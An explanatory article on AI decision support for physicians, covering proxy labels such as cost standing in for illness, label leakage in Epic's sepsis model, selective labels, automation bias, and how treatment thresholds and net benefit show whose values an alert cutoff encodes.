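# Misaligned goals and unnoticed influence in AI decision support for physicians

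## What AI decision support is and where a physician's decision can go wrong

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient while the clinician is deciding what to do. *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* (Rahdari, Shaikh et al., 2026) traces CDS from hospital monitoring systems of the 1950s and 1960s to the "expert systems" of the 1970s, such as MYCIN, which applied hand-written rules to imitate a specialist's diagnosis. Statistical models came next, and then large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and answer questions in free prose. With few exceptions, the physician still makes the final decision. But AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, describes a shift in the clinician's role from decision-maker to reviewer of AI output, the "final filter" between a model's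 error and the patient.

That arrangement can fail because the software has a goal other than good care for this patient, or because the physician gives its advice more or less weight than it deserves. Either failure may be invisible on the screen.

### Four kinds of tool

Rule-based alerts are the simplest kind of decision support. Hospital staff or a software vendor write rules of the form "if X, then Y", and the program checks new entries in the patient's electronic record against them. It uses coded facts such as the drug the physician has just ordered, the allergy list, and the latest kidney test, and shows a warning box if a rule applies. A rule may be outdated or far too broad, but someone with access to it can read it and find out why it triggered a warning.

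A risk score replaces the hand-written rule with a statistical model fitted to the records of past patients. The model takes in vital signs, laboratory results, age and earlier diagnoses, and produces a number, such as the estimated chance that a patient will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Hospitals usually set a cutoff above which an alert appears. These tools often come built into the record system. *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (Angus, Khera and colleagues, October 2025), the report of a summit convened by the medical journal JAMA, attributes their wide availability partly to some having escaped oversight by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and partly to the apparently modest cost of switching one on. It also describes a sepsis alert that spread without prior peer-reviewed evaluation and proved to have high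 rates of missed cases and false alarms.

Image readers analyze medical images such as retinal photographs, chest radiographs and heart ultrasounds. They return a finding ("signs of diabetic eye disease") or mark a suspicious area for the radiologist to look at. Regulation and adoption have gone furthest for these tools. The FDA has cleared more than 1,200 clinical AI tools, most of them for imaging, and Angus and colleagues put the share of US health systems with some form of imaging AI at 90%.

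A physician using an LLM question-answering tool types a question in ordinary words, adds as much of the case as seems useful, and gets back a few paragraphs, often with citations. The best-known US example is OpenEvidence, a platform for clinicians that can summarize research, list possible diagnoses and suggest treatments. beSpacific's *Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool*, a repost of an NBC News report, likens using it to asking a colleague for an expert opinion. Physicians can start using such a tool without their hospital installing anything, and Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) notes that they often bypass the IT department.

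Less is known about how they read the answers. Rahdari and colleagues watched 12 clinicians work through vignettes, written cases that stand in for real patients. The clinicians gave the model plenty of context, then skimmed its reply for a single confirming detail and moved on. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but these clinicians reviewed the replies less carefully than the phrase "final filter" suggests.

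The four kinds overlap in practice. AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note, can also propose a diagnosis or treatment for the physician to verify.

### How many physicians use them

The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026. Its press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), puts the share who use AI in their practices at 81%, "more than double" the 38% of 2023. The survey itself, *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), labels that 81% "any awareness or use". It combines the 72% who named at least one use with the 9% who were unsure which uses their practice offered. The share naming a use rose from 38% in 2023 to 48% in 2024 and 72% in 2026, which is slightly less than double the 2023 figure. Even this comparison is rough, because the AMA changed its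 list of uses between surveys.

Most of that use is for tasks other than diagnosis. The most common is summarizing medical research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. Only 17% reported AI assistance with diagnosis, up from 12%. The survey gives no usable figure for how many physicians ask AI what treatment to choose. The closest category, at 30%, covers "discharge instructions, care plans, and/or progress notes", and much of that is paperwork done after a decision has been made.

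Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes research, published in JAMA in October 2026, on about 950,000 US clinicians who sent OpenEvidence some 270 million queries from the start of 2024 to the middle of 2026. Over those two and a half years, the number of clinicians using it in a given month grew from 355 to 703,265. Among physicians' questions, 33.1% concerned treatment and 13.9% diagnosis, according to the French-language summary *OpenEvidence* (2026). Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports that between 35% and 88% of questions, depending on specialty, lay outside the clinician's own field. A physician asking such a question is badly placed to spot a wrong answer.

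The study measured use, not whether the answers were right or whether patients did better. Three of its authors work for OpenEvidence, and JAMA's publisher licenses content to the platform. OpenEvidence told NBC News that about 650,000 US physicians actively use it. The study counted fewer, 556,200 over two and a half years, perhaps because it included only verified clinicians. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) cites a November survey by Doximity, which sells AI tools to physicians, in which more than half of physicians reported using AI daily. The AMA did not ask about daily use at work, so the two surveys can't be compared on this point.

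### One patient, from record to order

In an invented case, a 68-year-old woman arrives in an emergency department at night, confused and short of breath. A nurse enters a temperature of 38.3 °C, a pulse of 118 and a low blood pressure, and the laboratory adds a raised white cell count. The hospital's risk model combines these values with her age and past diagnoses to produce a score of 0.34. This is above the cutoff of 0.30 that the hospital has set, so a banner opens on the physician's screen, showing a high risk of sepsis and a prepared set of orders for blood cultures, antibiotics and rapid intravenous fluid. The physician, who has nine other patients, examines the woman, signs the orders and moves on.

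A wrong aim enters between the record and the score, when developers choose what the model will predict. They have to choose something that hospitals write down, such as a billing code for sepsis, which serves as a proxy label (a recorded stand-in for what the physician wants to know). If they chose the billing code, 0.34 is the chance that a patient like this one will later carry that code, which depends on the hospital's billing habits as well as on how ill she is. A system's *inferred objective* is the goal it in effect pursues, judging from what its makers trained or configured it to score well on. The term doesn't imply that the makers or the software intended that goal. It also differs from accuracy, because a model can predict billing codes almost perfectly and still misdirect the physician, and testing it against more billing codes will not reveal the problem.

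Between the alert and the order, a physician can give the advice too much or too little weight. Suppose the woman actually has heart failure, which rapid fluid can make worse, and her swollen legs and distended neck veins suggest it. A physician who would have recognized this unaided but orders the fluid because of the banner has shown *over-reliance*, which means following advice further than its merits justify. Now suppose the patient does have sepsis, but the physician, after a week of false alarms, closes the banner without reading it. This is *under-reliance*, the rejection of advice that would have improved the decision. Trials measure the two separately, as relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance. The tendency behind over-reliance is *automation bias*, in which users give automated advice more weight than it merits and so adopt its errors.

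Automation bias produces two kinds of error. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* quotes the usual definitions: a *commission error* is "following incorrect advice", and an *omission error* is "failing to act because of not being prompted to do so". Giving fluid to the patient with heart failure is a commission error. It would be an omission error if the score were 0.27, no banner appeared, and the physician, who is used to seeing one when sepsis is likely, did not consider sepsis. Omission errors are harder to catch afterwards because there was no advice on the screen to question.

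Even a tool without machine learning can cause both. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested rule-based alerts on simulated prescribing tasks. Prescribing errors fell by 58.8% when the alerts were correct and rose by 86.6% when the software was wrong. Participants acted on false alerts, and when the software failed to give a needed alert, they missed 28.7% more errors than they did without decision support. Many of the missed errors could have injured a patient, and some could have been lethal.

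### From the cockpit to the clinic

The idea of automation bias came from aviation. By the mid-1990s, airliners carried computers that flew the aircraft, worked out fuel-efficient routes and diagnosed faults. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, examined automation bias among the people who used these computers. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) had pilots fly scenarios with built-in opportunities for both omission and commission errors. It defined automation bias by these errors, which arise when people use the computer's cues as a shortcut and stop searching carefully for information themselves. The pilot then relies on the aid instead of the instruments it was meant to supplement.

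Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether automated aids cause people to miss things or whether inattentive people would miss them anyway. They put 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator, half with an automated aid and half with instruments alone. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the response rate was far lower in the group with the aid. The report *Automation*, which also compared performance on identical events with and without an aid, concluded that omission errors came from having the aid and not from general complacency. It also found that the aid modestly improved performance on the events where it did not fail. Similarly, the software in the prescribing experiment helped when it was right and did harm when it was wrong.

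Researchers have since found the bias in several medical settings. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease consultation, includes examples. Radiologists misclassified mammograms when a supposed AI program suggested the wrong reading. In another study, clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, and one patient in ten received unnecessary drugs as a result.

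Researchers who study how people work with machines had tied automation bias to multitasking, as when a pilot watches many instruments at once. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed the literature and also found the bias in single tasks, typically diagnosis, where checking the computer's answer takes considerable effort. The evidence was incomplete because few of the studies reported whether the effect was statistically significant against a control condition. If they are right that the effort of checking one difficult answer is enough to cause the bias, relieving a physician of other work will not remove it.

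### How wrong aim and wrong weight combine

Wrong aim and wrong weight can each occur without the other. For example, a physician can rely too much on a tool with the right aim, or catch every error made by a tool with the wrong one. The damage multiplies when both occur.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, a physician uses a well-aimed tool. Her first judgment is right and the tool is wrong for 80 patients, and the reverse is true for 120. She switches to the tool's answer in half of those 120 cases, which corrects 60 errors. She also switches in some of the 80 cases where she was right and the tool was wrong, 25% of them under moderate reliance and 75% under heavy reliance. With a badly aimed tool, those 80 cases become 200 and the other figures stay the same.

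| Tool and physician | Errors added | Errors corrected | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-aimed tool, moderate reliance | 20 | 60 | 40 fewer errors |
| Badly aimed tool, moderate reliance | 50 | 60 | 10 fewer errors |
| Well-aimed tool, heavy reliance | 60 | 60 | no change |
| Badly aimed tool, heavy reliance | 150 | 60 | 90 more errors |

Bad aim alone adds 30 errors and heavy reliance alone adds 40, but together they add 130. The example slightly overstates the harm from heavy reliance, since a physician who accepts more bad advice will probably accept more good advice too. If she also accepted 75% of the good advice, the last row would still show 60 more errors.

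These numbers also change in a real hospital. AHRQ points out that people monitor an automated system less closely when it is highly reliable, so physicians may check a better tool less. Angus and colleagues add that a tool's effects depend heavily on its interface, its users' training and the setting. Suppose a vendor repairs the badly aimed tool so that only 100 patients, not 200, get wrong advice that contradicts a physician's correct judgment. If physicians respond by following such advice half the time instead of a quarter, the tool still adds 50 errors, as many as before the repair.

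## Risk models that predict a stand-in for the clinical question

A risk model learns to predict the values in a database column, which someone has to choose to stand in for the clinical question. Even competent developers can therefore build a tool that predicts the wrong thing.

### How a question becomes a label

Suppose a health system wants to know which patients need extra nursing support at home. Its records do not measure need directly, so the developers choose something recorded that tends to go with it, such as hospital admissions, the number of diagnoses or total bills. They also decide which patients to include, how far ahead to look and what value counts as a "yes". The resulting column of data is the proxy label. Training software then adjusts the model to match the labels of past patients as closely as possible, using no other information about need. Finally, the developers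 test the model on new patients, usually against the same proxy label.

As with the sepsis billing codes, that check can't reveal a bad choice of column. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the label higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If some patients need a lot of help but have small bills, a model with an AUROC of 0.95 for predicting high bills will rank them low, and a more accurate model will do so more reliably.

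### Cost in place of illness

The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. US health systems used software of this kind to find patients with complex needs and offer them additional help. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, patients who scored at or above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for enrollment, and those from the 55th to the 96th were flagged for possible enrollment, depending on their doctor's advice. Doctors received no prompt about patients with lower scores.

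The algorithm predicted health care costs. Sicker people tend to cost more, but costs also depend on access to care, and the US system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. So Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had on average 26% more chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that the bias cut the number of Black patients identified for extra care by more than half. According to the study's abstract, correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving additional help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

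A hypothetical example shows how changing the label could do this. Patients A and B each have five chronic illnesses, and patient C has three. A sees specialists often and will cost $14,000 next year. B struggles to get appointments and will cost $8,000, while C will cost $10,000. A model that predicts cost perfectly ranks them A, C, B, so if the program has two places, B doesn't get one. If the developers train the same algorithm on the same patients' data but use the number of chronic illnesses as the label, A and B tie for first and both get places.

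The new column can also miss illness, because a diagnosis enters the record only when a doctor makes it. If B's missed appointments keep two of the five illnesses out of the chart, B drops to the same rank as C again. The 46.5% figure is for a ranking with no disparity, and a developer who switches labels may remove only part of the disparity.

These numbers apply to one product as it was before the study was published in 2019, and they don't measure bias in the care-management software sold today. The case has since become a standard example in research on how developers choose prediction targets.

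### Sepsis as clinicians recorded it

Some labels record what physicians themselves did. A model that learns from such a label learns, in part, to predict physicians.

Epic Systems, a vendor of electronic record software, released the first version of its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a risk score, here from 0 to 100. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters. According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and defined the onset as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. Karandeep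 Singh, a researcher at Michigan Medicine, objected that this trains a model to predict the sepsis clinicians recognize, at the time they recognize it. If clinicians missed a case and the hospital didn't bill for it, the training data recorded the patient as not having sepsis.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Singh, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine, using a definition of sepsis closer to the one federal agencies use. They found an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalized patients, and only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis later in the stay. Alerts are most useful when treatment is late, but of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model identified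 only 183 who had not received timely antibiotics.

Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would produce fewer false positives and suit attending physicians and nurses better. A higher threshold would also miss more cases, and the AUROC would still be 0.63 because it doesn't depend on the threshold. Singh and Epic disagreed about the label, meaning what counts as sepsis and when it starts. Singh did not accuse Epic of a faulty analysis.

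Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how well the model performed before clinicians had acted. They evaluated its predictions up to three time cutoffs in 77,582 hospitalizations at the same center. The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test, which clinicians use to judge how severe an infection is.

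| Predictions counted | AUROC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The bottom row is the most relevant to clinical use, because an alert is informative only if the physician doesn't yet suspect sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis hospitalizations, clinicians had ordered something on the list before the patient met the formal criteria. On predictions made before any such order, the model did no better than chance.

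The researchers attribute much of this to *label leakage*, in which a model's inputs include signs of the answer that appear only after someone suspects it. The first version's inputs included antibiotic orders. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, suggested in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) that some of the data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion". The results fit this explanation. Accuracy fell furthest, to 0.53, when Kamran and colleagues excluded predictions made after a blood culture order, which clinicians may place precisely because they strongly suspect sepsis. It barely changed, to 0.61, when they did the same for fluids.

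Leakage can't explain the whole drop, because the record is also thinner early in a stay. Patients had a median of 22 orders at the first sign of treatment, against 79 when they met the criteria. To separate the two effects, the researchers built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, leaving out clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. That drop of 0.09 is more than half the size of Epic's 0.15 drop, and leakage from orders can't account for it. Leakage seems real but smaller than the headline figures suggest, though the evidence comes from one medical center.

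### What became of the Epic model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Unlike the original, it adds together many small decision trees, and it can be adjusted to each hospital's own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that by August 2025 organizations running 731 hospitals used the second version, while more than 100 organizations were still using the original.

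They followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one on the same patients. When they counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of recognizing sepsis, the new version's range fell to 0.80 to 0.90. This decline is much smaller than the steep drop at Michigan, which suggests the new version depends far less on clinicians having acted first.

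The model still raises many false alarms. With the cutoff set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. To find one case that would develop within the next 12 hours, the hospital would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts. The AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 also describes whole hospital stays. It fell to between 0.72 and 0.83 when Wong and colleagues judged each prediction separately, by whether sepsis followed at any later point in the stay. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, many researchers evaluate such models patient by patient, for example on each patient's highest prediction. Physicians, however, see one score at a time and have to base their decision on it.

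The label has improved less than the model. Wong and colleagues used Sepsis-3, a consensus definition that requires both suspected infection and signs of organ failure. In the records, suspected infection means that a clinician ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. Patients whose sepsis nobody treats are therefore still not counted as cases, so no evaluation using this label can show whether the model finds them.

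The alerts may also come too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* surveyed 153 clinicians at three medical centers, who read vignettes based on eight real sepsis cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they would have started 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. An alert four hours before that onset would look early in a validation study but would come three hours after these clinicians, on average, would have started antibiotics. The second version's median warning time ranged from 1.9 to 10.3 hours before onset across the four health systems, so at some of them a typical correct alert may come after a good clinician would have started treatment. This comparison is rough because the cases differ.

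A better AUROC also does not establish that patients do better, and the validation was not designed to measure whether they do. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that deployed systems sometimes fail to improve outcomes even when their models predict accurately on the training data.

### Patients without a test result

Even a sound label can be missing for most patients. When a model is meant to predict a test result, its developers have results only for the patients whom physicians chose to test. Statisticians call these *selective labels*.

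In an invented example, 100 patients with chest pain have identical records. The physician examines them and sends the 20 who are gray and sweating for a test of their heart arteries, which finds a blockage in 10. Among the other 80, two have a blockage that nobody looks for. A model trained on the test results estimates that a patient with this record has a 50% chance of a blockage, but the true figure for the whole group is 12%. The model can't correct for this because its data don't include the grayness and sweating that guided the physician.

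In *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, a talk on joint work with the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, Obermeyer describes a serious attempt to get around this. They used 246,265 emergency visits and trained a model to predict blocked heart arteries. Physicians had left 98% to 99% of patients untested. The model sorted the tested patients well, with blockages in 1.6% of its lowest-risk group and 52% of its highest. For untested patients, a high score could mean that the physician had missed something or had seen a good reason not to test.

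The researchers looked for other evidence of missed heart attacks. Of the untested patients the model ranked as high-risk, 15.6% had an adverse event such as a diagnosed heart attack or death within 30 days. Their physicians may have known of the danger and judged that treatment would not help, so the researchers also checked high-risk patients who had not even had an electrocardiogram, a cheap test that emergency staff give to almost anyone they worry about. Of those patients, 4.9% had an adverse event.

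The other check used the fact that patients are tested more on some triage shifts than on others. Across all patients, arriving on a high-testing shift made no difference to death rates. Among the riskiest 1% to 2%, patients who arrived on a high-testing shift were 32% less likely to die over the next year. This is the most persuasive part, since the shift a patient arrives on should have little to do with what the physician sees at the bedside. The check also required two years of history before each visit and a year of follow-up, which few developers have.

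Some developers abandon a model when they find that it doesn't answer the clinical question. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports an interview with a data scientist whose team wanted to flag clinic patients at risk of celiac disease. The first model predicted test results accurately. Then the data scientist noticed a problem that the accuracy figures had not revealed: the patients with test results were those who already looked sick to a doctor, but the clinic meant to run the model on everybody. The team found no workaround and dropped the project.

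### Shortcuts

Leaked antibiotic orders cause a problem similar to *shortcut learning*, in which a model reaches high accuracy by using a feature that accompanies the label in the training data but is not part of the disease.

A model trained to detect collapsed lungs on chest radiographs can score well largely by detecting chest tubes. A common treatment for a collapsed lung is a tube through the chest wall that lets the trapped air out, and hospital archives contain many films labeled "collapsed lung" that were taken after the tube went in. The tube appears as a bright, hard-edged line, while the margin of the lung can be very faint. A model that relies on the tube will do worst on patients who don't have one yet, whose physicians need the diagnosis.

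Testing on more films from the same archive won't reveal the fault, because they contain the same tubes. Developers can find it by testing films with and without a tube separately, much as the sepsis researchers separated predictions made before and after treatment. Both checks require someone to suspect the particular shortcut first.

### Why developers keep choosing such targets

Such targets also appear in tools other than the two famous products. For *Burying the Lead*, Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues (2025) searched for papers from January 2023 to June 2024 that presented decision support tools built on the free text of patient records. Ten papers met their criteria. They compared what each model predicted with what it should have predicted, given its stated clinical goal, and found that three of the ten had an invalid target.

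One tool was meant to sort referrals to ear, nose and throat specialists by a hospital's priority criteria, but it learned from past decisions that had not always followed those criteria. Another was meant to catch depression that clinicians were missing in cancer patients, but its training data recorded every missed case as "no depression". A third was meant to suggest the best treatment for low back pain, but it predicted which treatment patients had been referred to and had no data on whether they recovered.

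The developers knew about the problem and discussed it in all three papers, but they carried on because a better dataset would have taken too long to get or did not exist. They justified this with goals that the data could still serve, such as faster triage or measuring how much an additional source of data improved the predictions. The summaries omit these warnings. The abstract of the back pain paper describes the models as "suggesting optimal treatments for individual patients". Ten papers can't show how common the fault is across medicine, and Kernahan and colleagues may have missed some cases because they could only judge from what each paper disclosed.

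Interviews by Guerdan and colleagues help explain the pattern. The researchers asked 15 data scientists, seven in healthcare and eight in education, how they had picked targets in past projects. Besides validity, the data scientists considered how well a model could predict the target, how simple the target was to explain, what it cost and whether it would carry over to other sites. Several set a strict minimum for predictive performance, and one would not proceed below an AUROC of 0.7. The data scientists were more flexible about validity, accepting flaws in it if the stakes seemed low or the alternative was expensive.

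That favors targets that are easy to predict. One healthcare data scientist set out to predict the complications of diabetes, found heart disease hard to predict and switched to kidney disease. The model's inputs included kidney measurements closely related to the definition of the new outcome, so good accuracy was almost guaranteed. The data scientist accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, and would have been stricter with a clinical tool. But a published method can look very much like a clinical tool, as the back pain abstract shows.

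### A statistical test for the wrong target

In these examples, people caught bad targets by thinking hard about one model at a time. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) offers a general procedure for catching them. The term "discriminant validity" comes from psychological testing, where a depression questionnaire has it if it measures depression and not a related condition such as anxiety.

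The tester names one or more acceptable stand-ins for what the model should predict, and one outcome it should not predict. For a depression tool, an acceptable stand-in might be a specialist's diagnosis, and the outcome it should not predict might be chronic pain.

1. Using a set of patients held back for the purpose, rescale the model's score into a probability of depression and, separately, into a probability of chronic pain.
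2. For each patient in the evaluation data, measure how far each probability was from the truth. With squared error, a patient who has depression and got a probability of 0.7 gives a loss of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. If the same patient has no chronic pain and got 0.6 for it, that loss is (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36.
3. Subtract the loss for the intended outcome from the loss for the rival, here 0.36 − 0.09 = 0.27. A positive number means that the score did better on depression.
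4. Test whether the differences across all patients lean positive by more than chance would produce.

The test initially assumes that the model predicts the rival outcome at least as well as the intended one, and the model passes only if the data provide enough evidence against that assumption. If the tester names several acceptable stand-ins, the procedure ranks the losses within each patient and tests whether the rival tends to rank worst. A failure is inconclusive because there may just have been too few patients.

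Coston's examples do not use clinical data. In one, a model predicts law students' first-year grades from admission scores and college grades. The model passed with gender as the rival outcome but failed with race, which was the outcome it predicted best for 91% of applicants. A version trained to remove information about race also failed.

The rescaling in step 1 is meant to stop differences in how common the outcomes are from distorting the result, but it only partly succeeds. If a score were made of random numbers, rescaling would give every applicant the average rate of the outcome as a probability. In the law school data, 93% of applicants were White, so the average squared error for race would be 0.93 × 0.07, or about 0.07. For above-median grades, where the rate is one half, it would be 0.25. The random score would therefore seem to predict race far better than grades. Coston's conclusion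 about race probably still holds, because the model's AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common an outcome is, was 0.89 for race and between 0.63 and 0.76 for the measures of success.

The same arithmetic can make a medical model look better than it is. Suppose 5% of hospital patients develop sepsis and clinicians order blood cultures for 20%. A random score has an average loss of about 0.05 for sepsis and 0.16 for culture orders, so with enough patients it would pass the test as a predictor of sepsis rather than just culture orders. A hospital that uses the test should also compare AUROCs, or choose a rival outcome about as common as the disease.

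A model can also pass when the accepted stand-in is a poor one. Coston makes this point with criminal risk scores, which might predict re-arrest better than they predict a defendant's race even though re-arrest is a poor measure of crime. A pass doesn't cover patients missing from the evaluation data, such as those whom nobody tested, and it rules out only the rival that the tester named. Someone who accepted cost as a stand-in for illness and tested the care-management algorithm against race might well have passed it. To catch the fault, the tester would have had to name illness as the target and cost as the rival, and measure illness independently of the bills.

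## Thresholds, treatment rewards and predictions that make themselves true

Suppose developers avoid all these faults, and 20 of every 100 patients with a score of 0.20 have sepsis. The physician still can't tell from the score alone whether to treat, because that depends on how much treatment would help the 20 and how much it would harm the other 80. Whoever decides which scores trigger an alert has to weigh that benefit against that harm, and a vendor may weigh them differently from the physician who sees the alert.

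### The treatment threshold

Let p be the probability that a patient has the disease, B the net benefit of treating someone who has it, and H the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. On average, treating a patient brings a gain of pB and a loss of (1 − p)H, so treatment does more good than harm when

pB > (1 − p)H.

The *treatment threshold*, p∗, is the probability at which the two sides are equal. Then p∗B = H − p∗H, and hence

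p∗ = H/(H + B).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of H to B. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* gives the example of a 5% threshold, which implies that leaving a case untreated is 19 times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* instead derives the threshold from the relative harms. If missing a cancer does four times as much harm as an unneeded invasive procedure, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%.

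*Decision curve analysis revisited* calls this ratio "typically subjective" and notes that it varies between clinicians and between patients. Some of the variation has medical causes. If missing sepsis is nine times as bad as giving fluid needlessly, the threshold for giving fluid is a 10% probability of sepsis. In a patient with heart failure, needless fluid might do three times as much harm, which raises the threshold to 3/(3 + 9), or 25%.

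### Whose threshold the alert uses

Suppose a vendor sets a sepsis alert to appear at a predicted risk of 0.30. If the alert means "treat", this cutoff implies that H/B is 0.30/0.70, so missing a case is about 2.3 times as bad as treating unnecessarily. A physician who thinks it is nine times as bad would treat at a risk of 0.10 or higher.

Among 1,000 invented patients, 700 have a score of 0.02, 200 have a score of 0.20 and 100 have a score of 0.50. If the scores are right, 14, 40 and 50 patients in these groups, respectively, have sepsis, or 104 in all. The vendor and the physician disagree only about the 200 patients at 0.20, who trigger no alert. If the physician follows the alerts, 40 patients with sepsis miss early treatment, and 160 patients without it avoid unnecessary treatment. Counting each unnecessary treatment as one unit of harm, this choice loses 360 units of benefit by the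 physician's weights, or 93 by the vendor's, to avoid 160 units of harm. The cutoff therefore fits the vendor's values but not the physician's, although both accept every prediction.

A hospital may also pick a cutoff for practical reasons, such as keeping the number of alerts manageable. A physician who takes the absence of an alert as reassurance is then using that cutoff as a treatment threshold, although nobody chose it for that purpose.

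### Net benefit

Statisticians compare such rules by their *net benefit*:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p∗/(1 − p∗)

Here n is the number of patients, TP the number treated who have the disease, and FP the number treated who don't. The last factor equals H/B, so it converts the harm of unnecessary treatment into the same unit as the benefit of correct treatment. A net benefit of 44 per 1,000 patients is worth as much as treating 44 patients who have the disease and nobody else.

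| Rule | Patients treated | Sepsis cases treated | Correct decisions | Net benefit per 1,000 (physician's weights) | Net benefit per 1,000 (vendor's weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 89.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Treat at 0.30 or above | 100 | 50 | 89.6% | 44 | 29 |
| Treat at 0.10 or above | 300 | 90 | 77.6% | 67 | 0 |
| Treat everyone | 1,000 | 104 | 10.4% | 4 | −280 |

Overall accuracy treats a missed case and an unnecessary treatment as equally bad. By that measure, the vendor's alert is no better than treating nobody, and the physician's cutoff is worse than either. The AUROC doesn't depend on the cutoff, so it can't help choose one. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* gives the usual standard for net benefit, that a model adds clinical value if it beats both treating everyone and treating no one. Both cutoffs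 meet this standard under the physician's weights, but under the vendor's, the lower cutoff is no better than switching the tool off.

The formula doesn't specify whose weights to use. Bundorf and Polyakova (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making in Healthcare*, separate prediction, which software can improve, from preferences about the possible outcomes. They argue that expert advice from a machine imposes the expert's preferences on every patient. Patients often don't have settled preferences, and Bundorf and Polyakova see helping to form them as the physician's job. They concede that this defense of physicians depends on how well physicians tailor their advice.

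### Predictions that make themselves true

Many models predict an outcome, such as death within six months, rather than a disease. A patient at high risk of death may have a lot to gain from treatment or very little. If physicians withhold treatment because the predicted outlook is poor, the prediction can help cause the death.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical medical center that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The center trains a model to predict six-month survival from tumor growth rate. It then reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the best outlook, who have slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiation, so the center has withdrawn radiotherapy from the patients it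 helped.

With invented numbers, suppose there are 100 patients of each kind and the center used to treat them all.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumors treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors among 100 with slow-growing tumors | 60 | 60 |
| Survivors among 100 with fast-growing tumors | 40 | 20 |
| AUROC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

When each survivor is paired with each patient who died, and ties count as half, the survivor had the better prediction in 6,000 of 10,000 pairs before the change and in 6,800 of 9,600 afterward. The model looks better because twenty more patients died, which widened the gap between the two groups.

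The reverse can also happen. If a model flags people at high risk of a heart attack and they get an effective drug that nobody received before, fewer of them have heart attacks and the AUROC falls. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC might withdraw a model that was saving lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues say effective treatment might explain disappointing results such as those for the Epic sepsis model.

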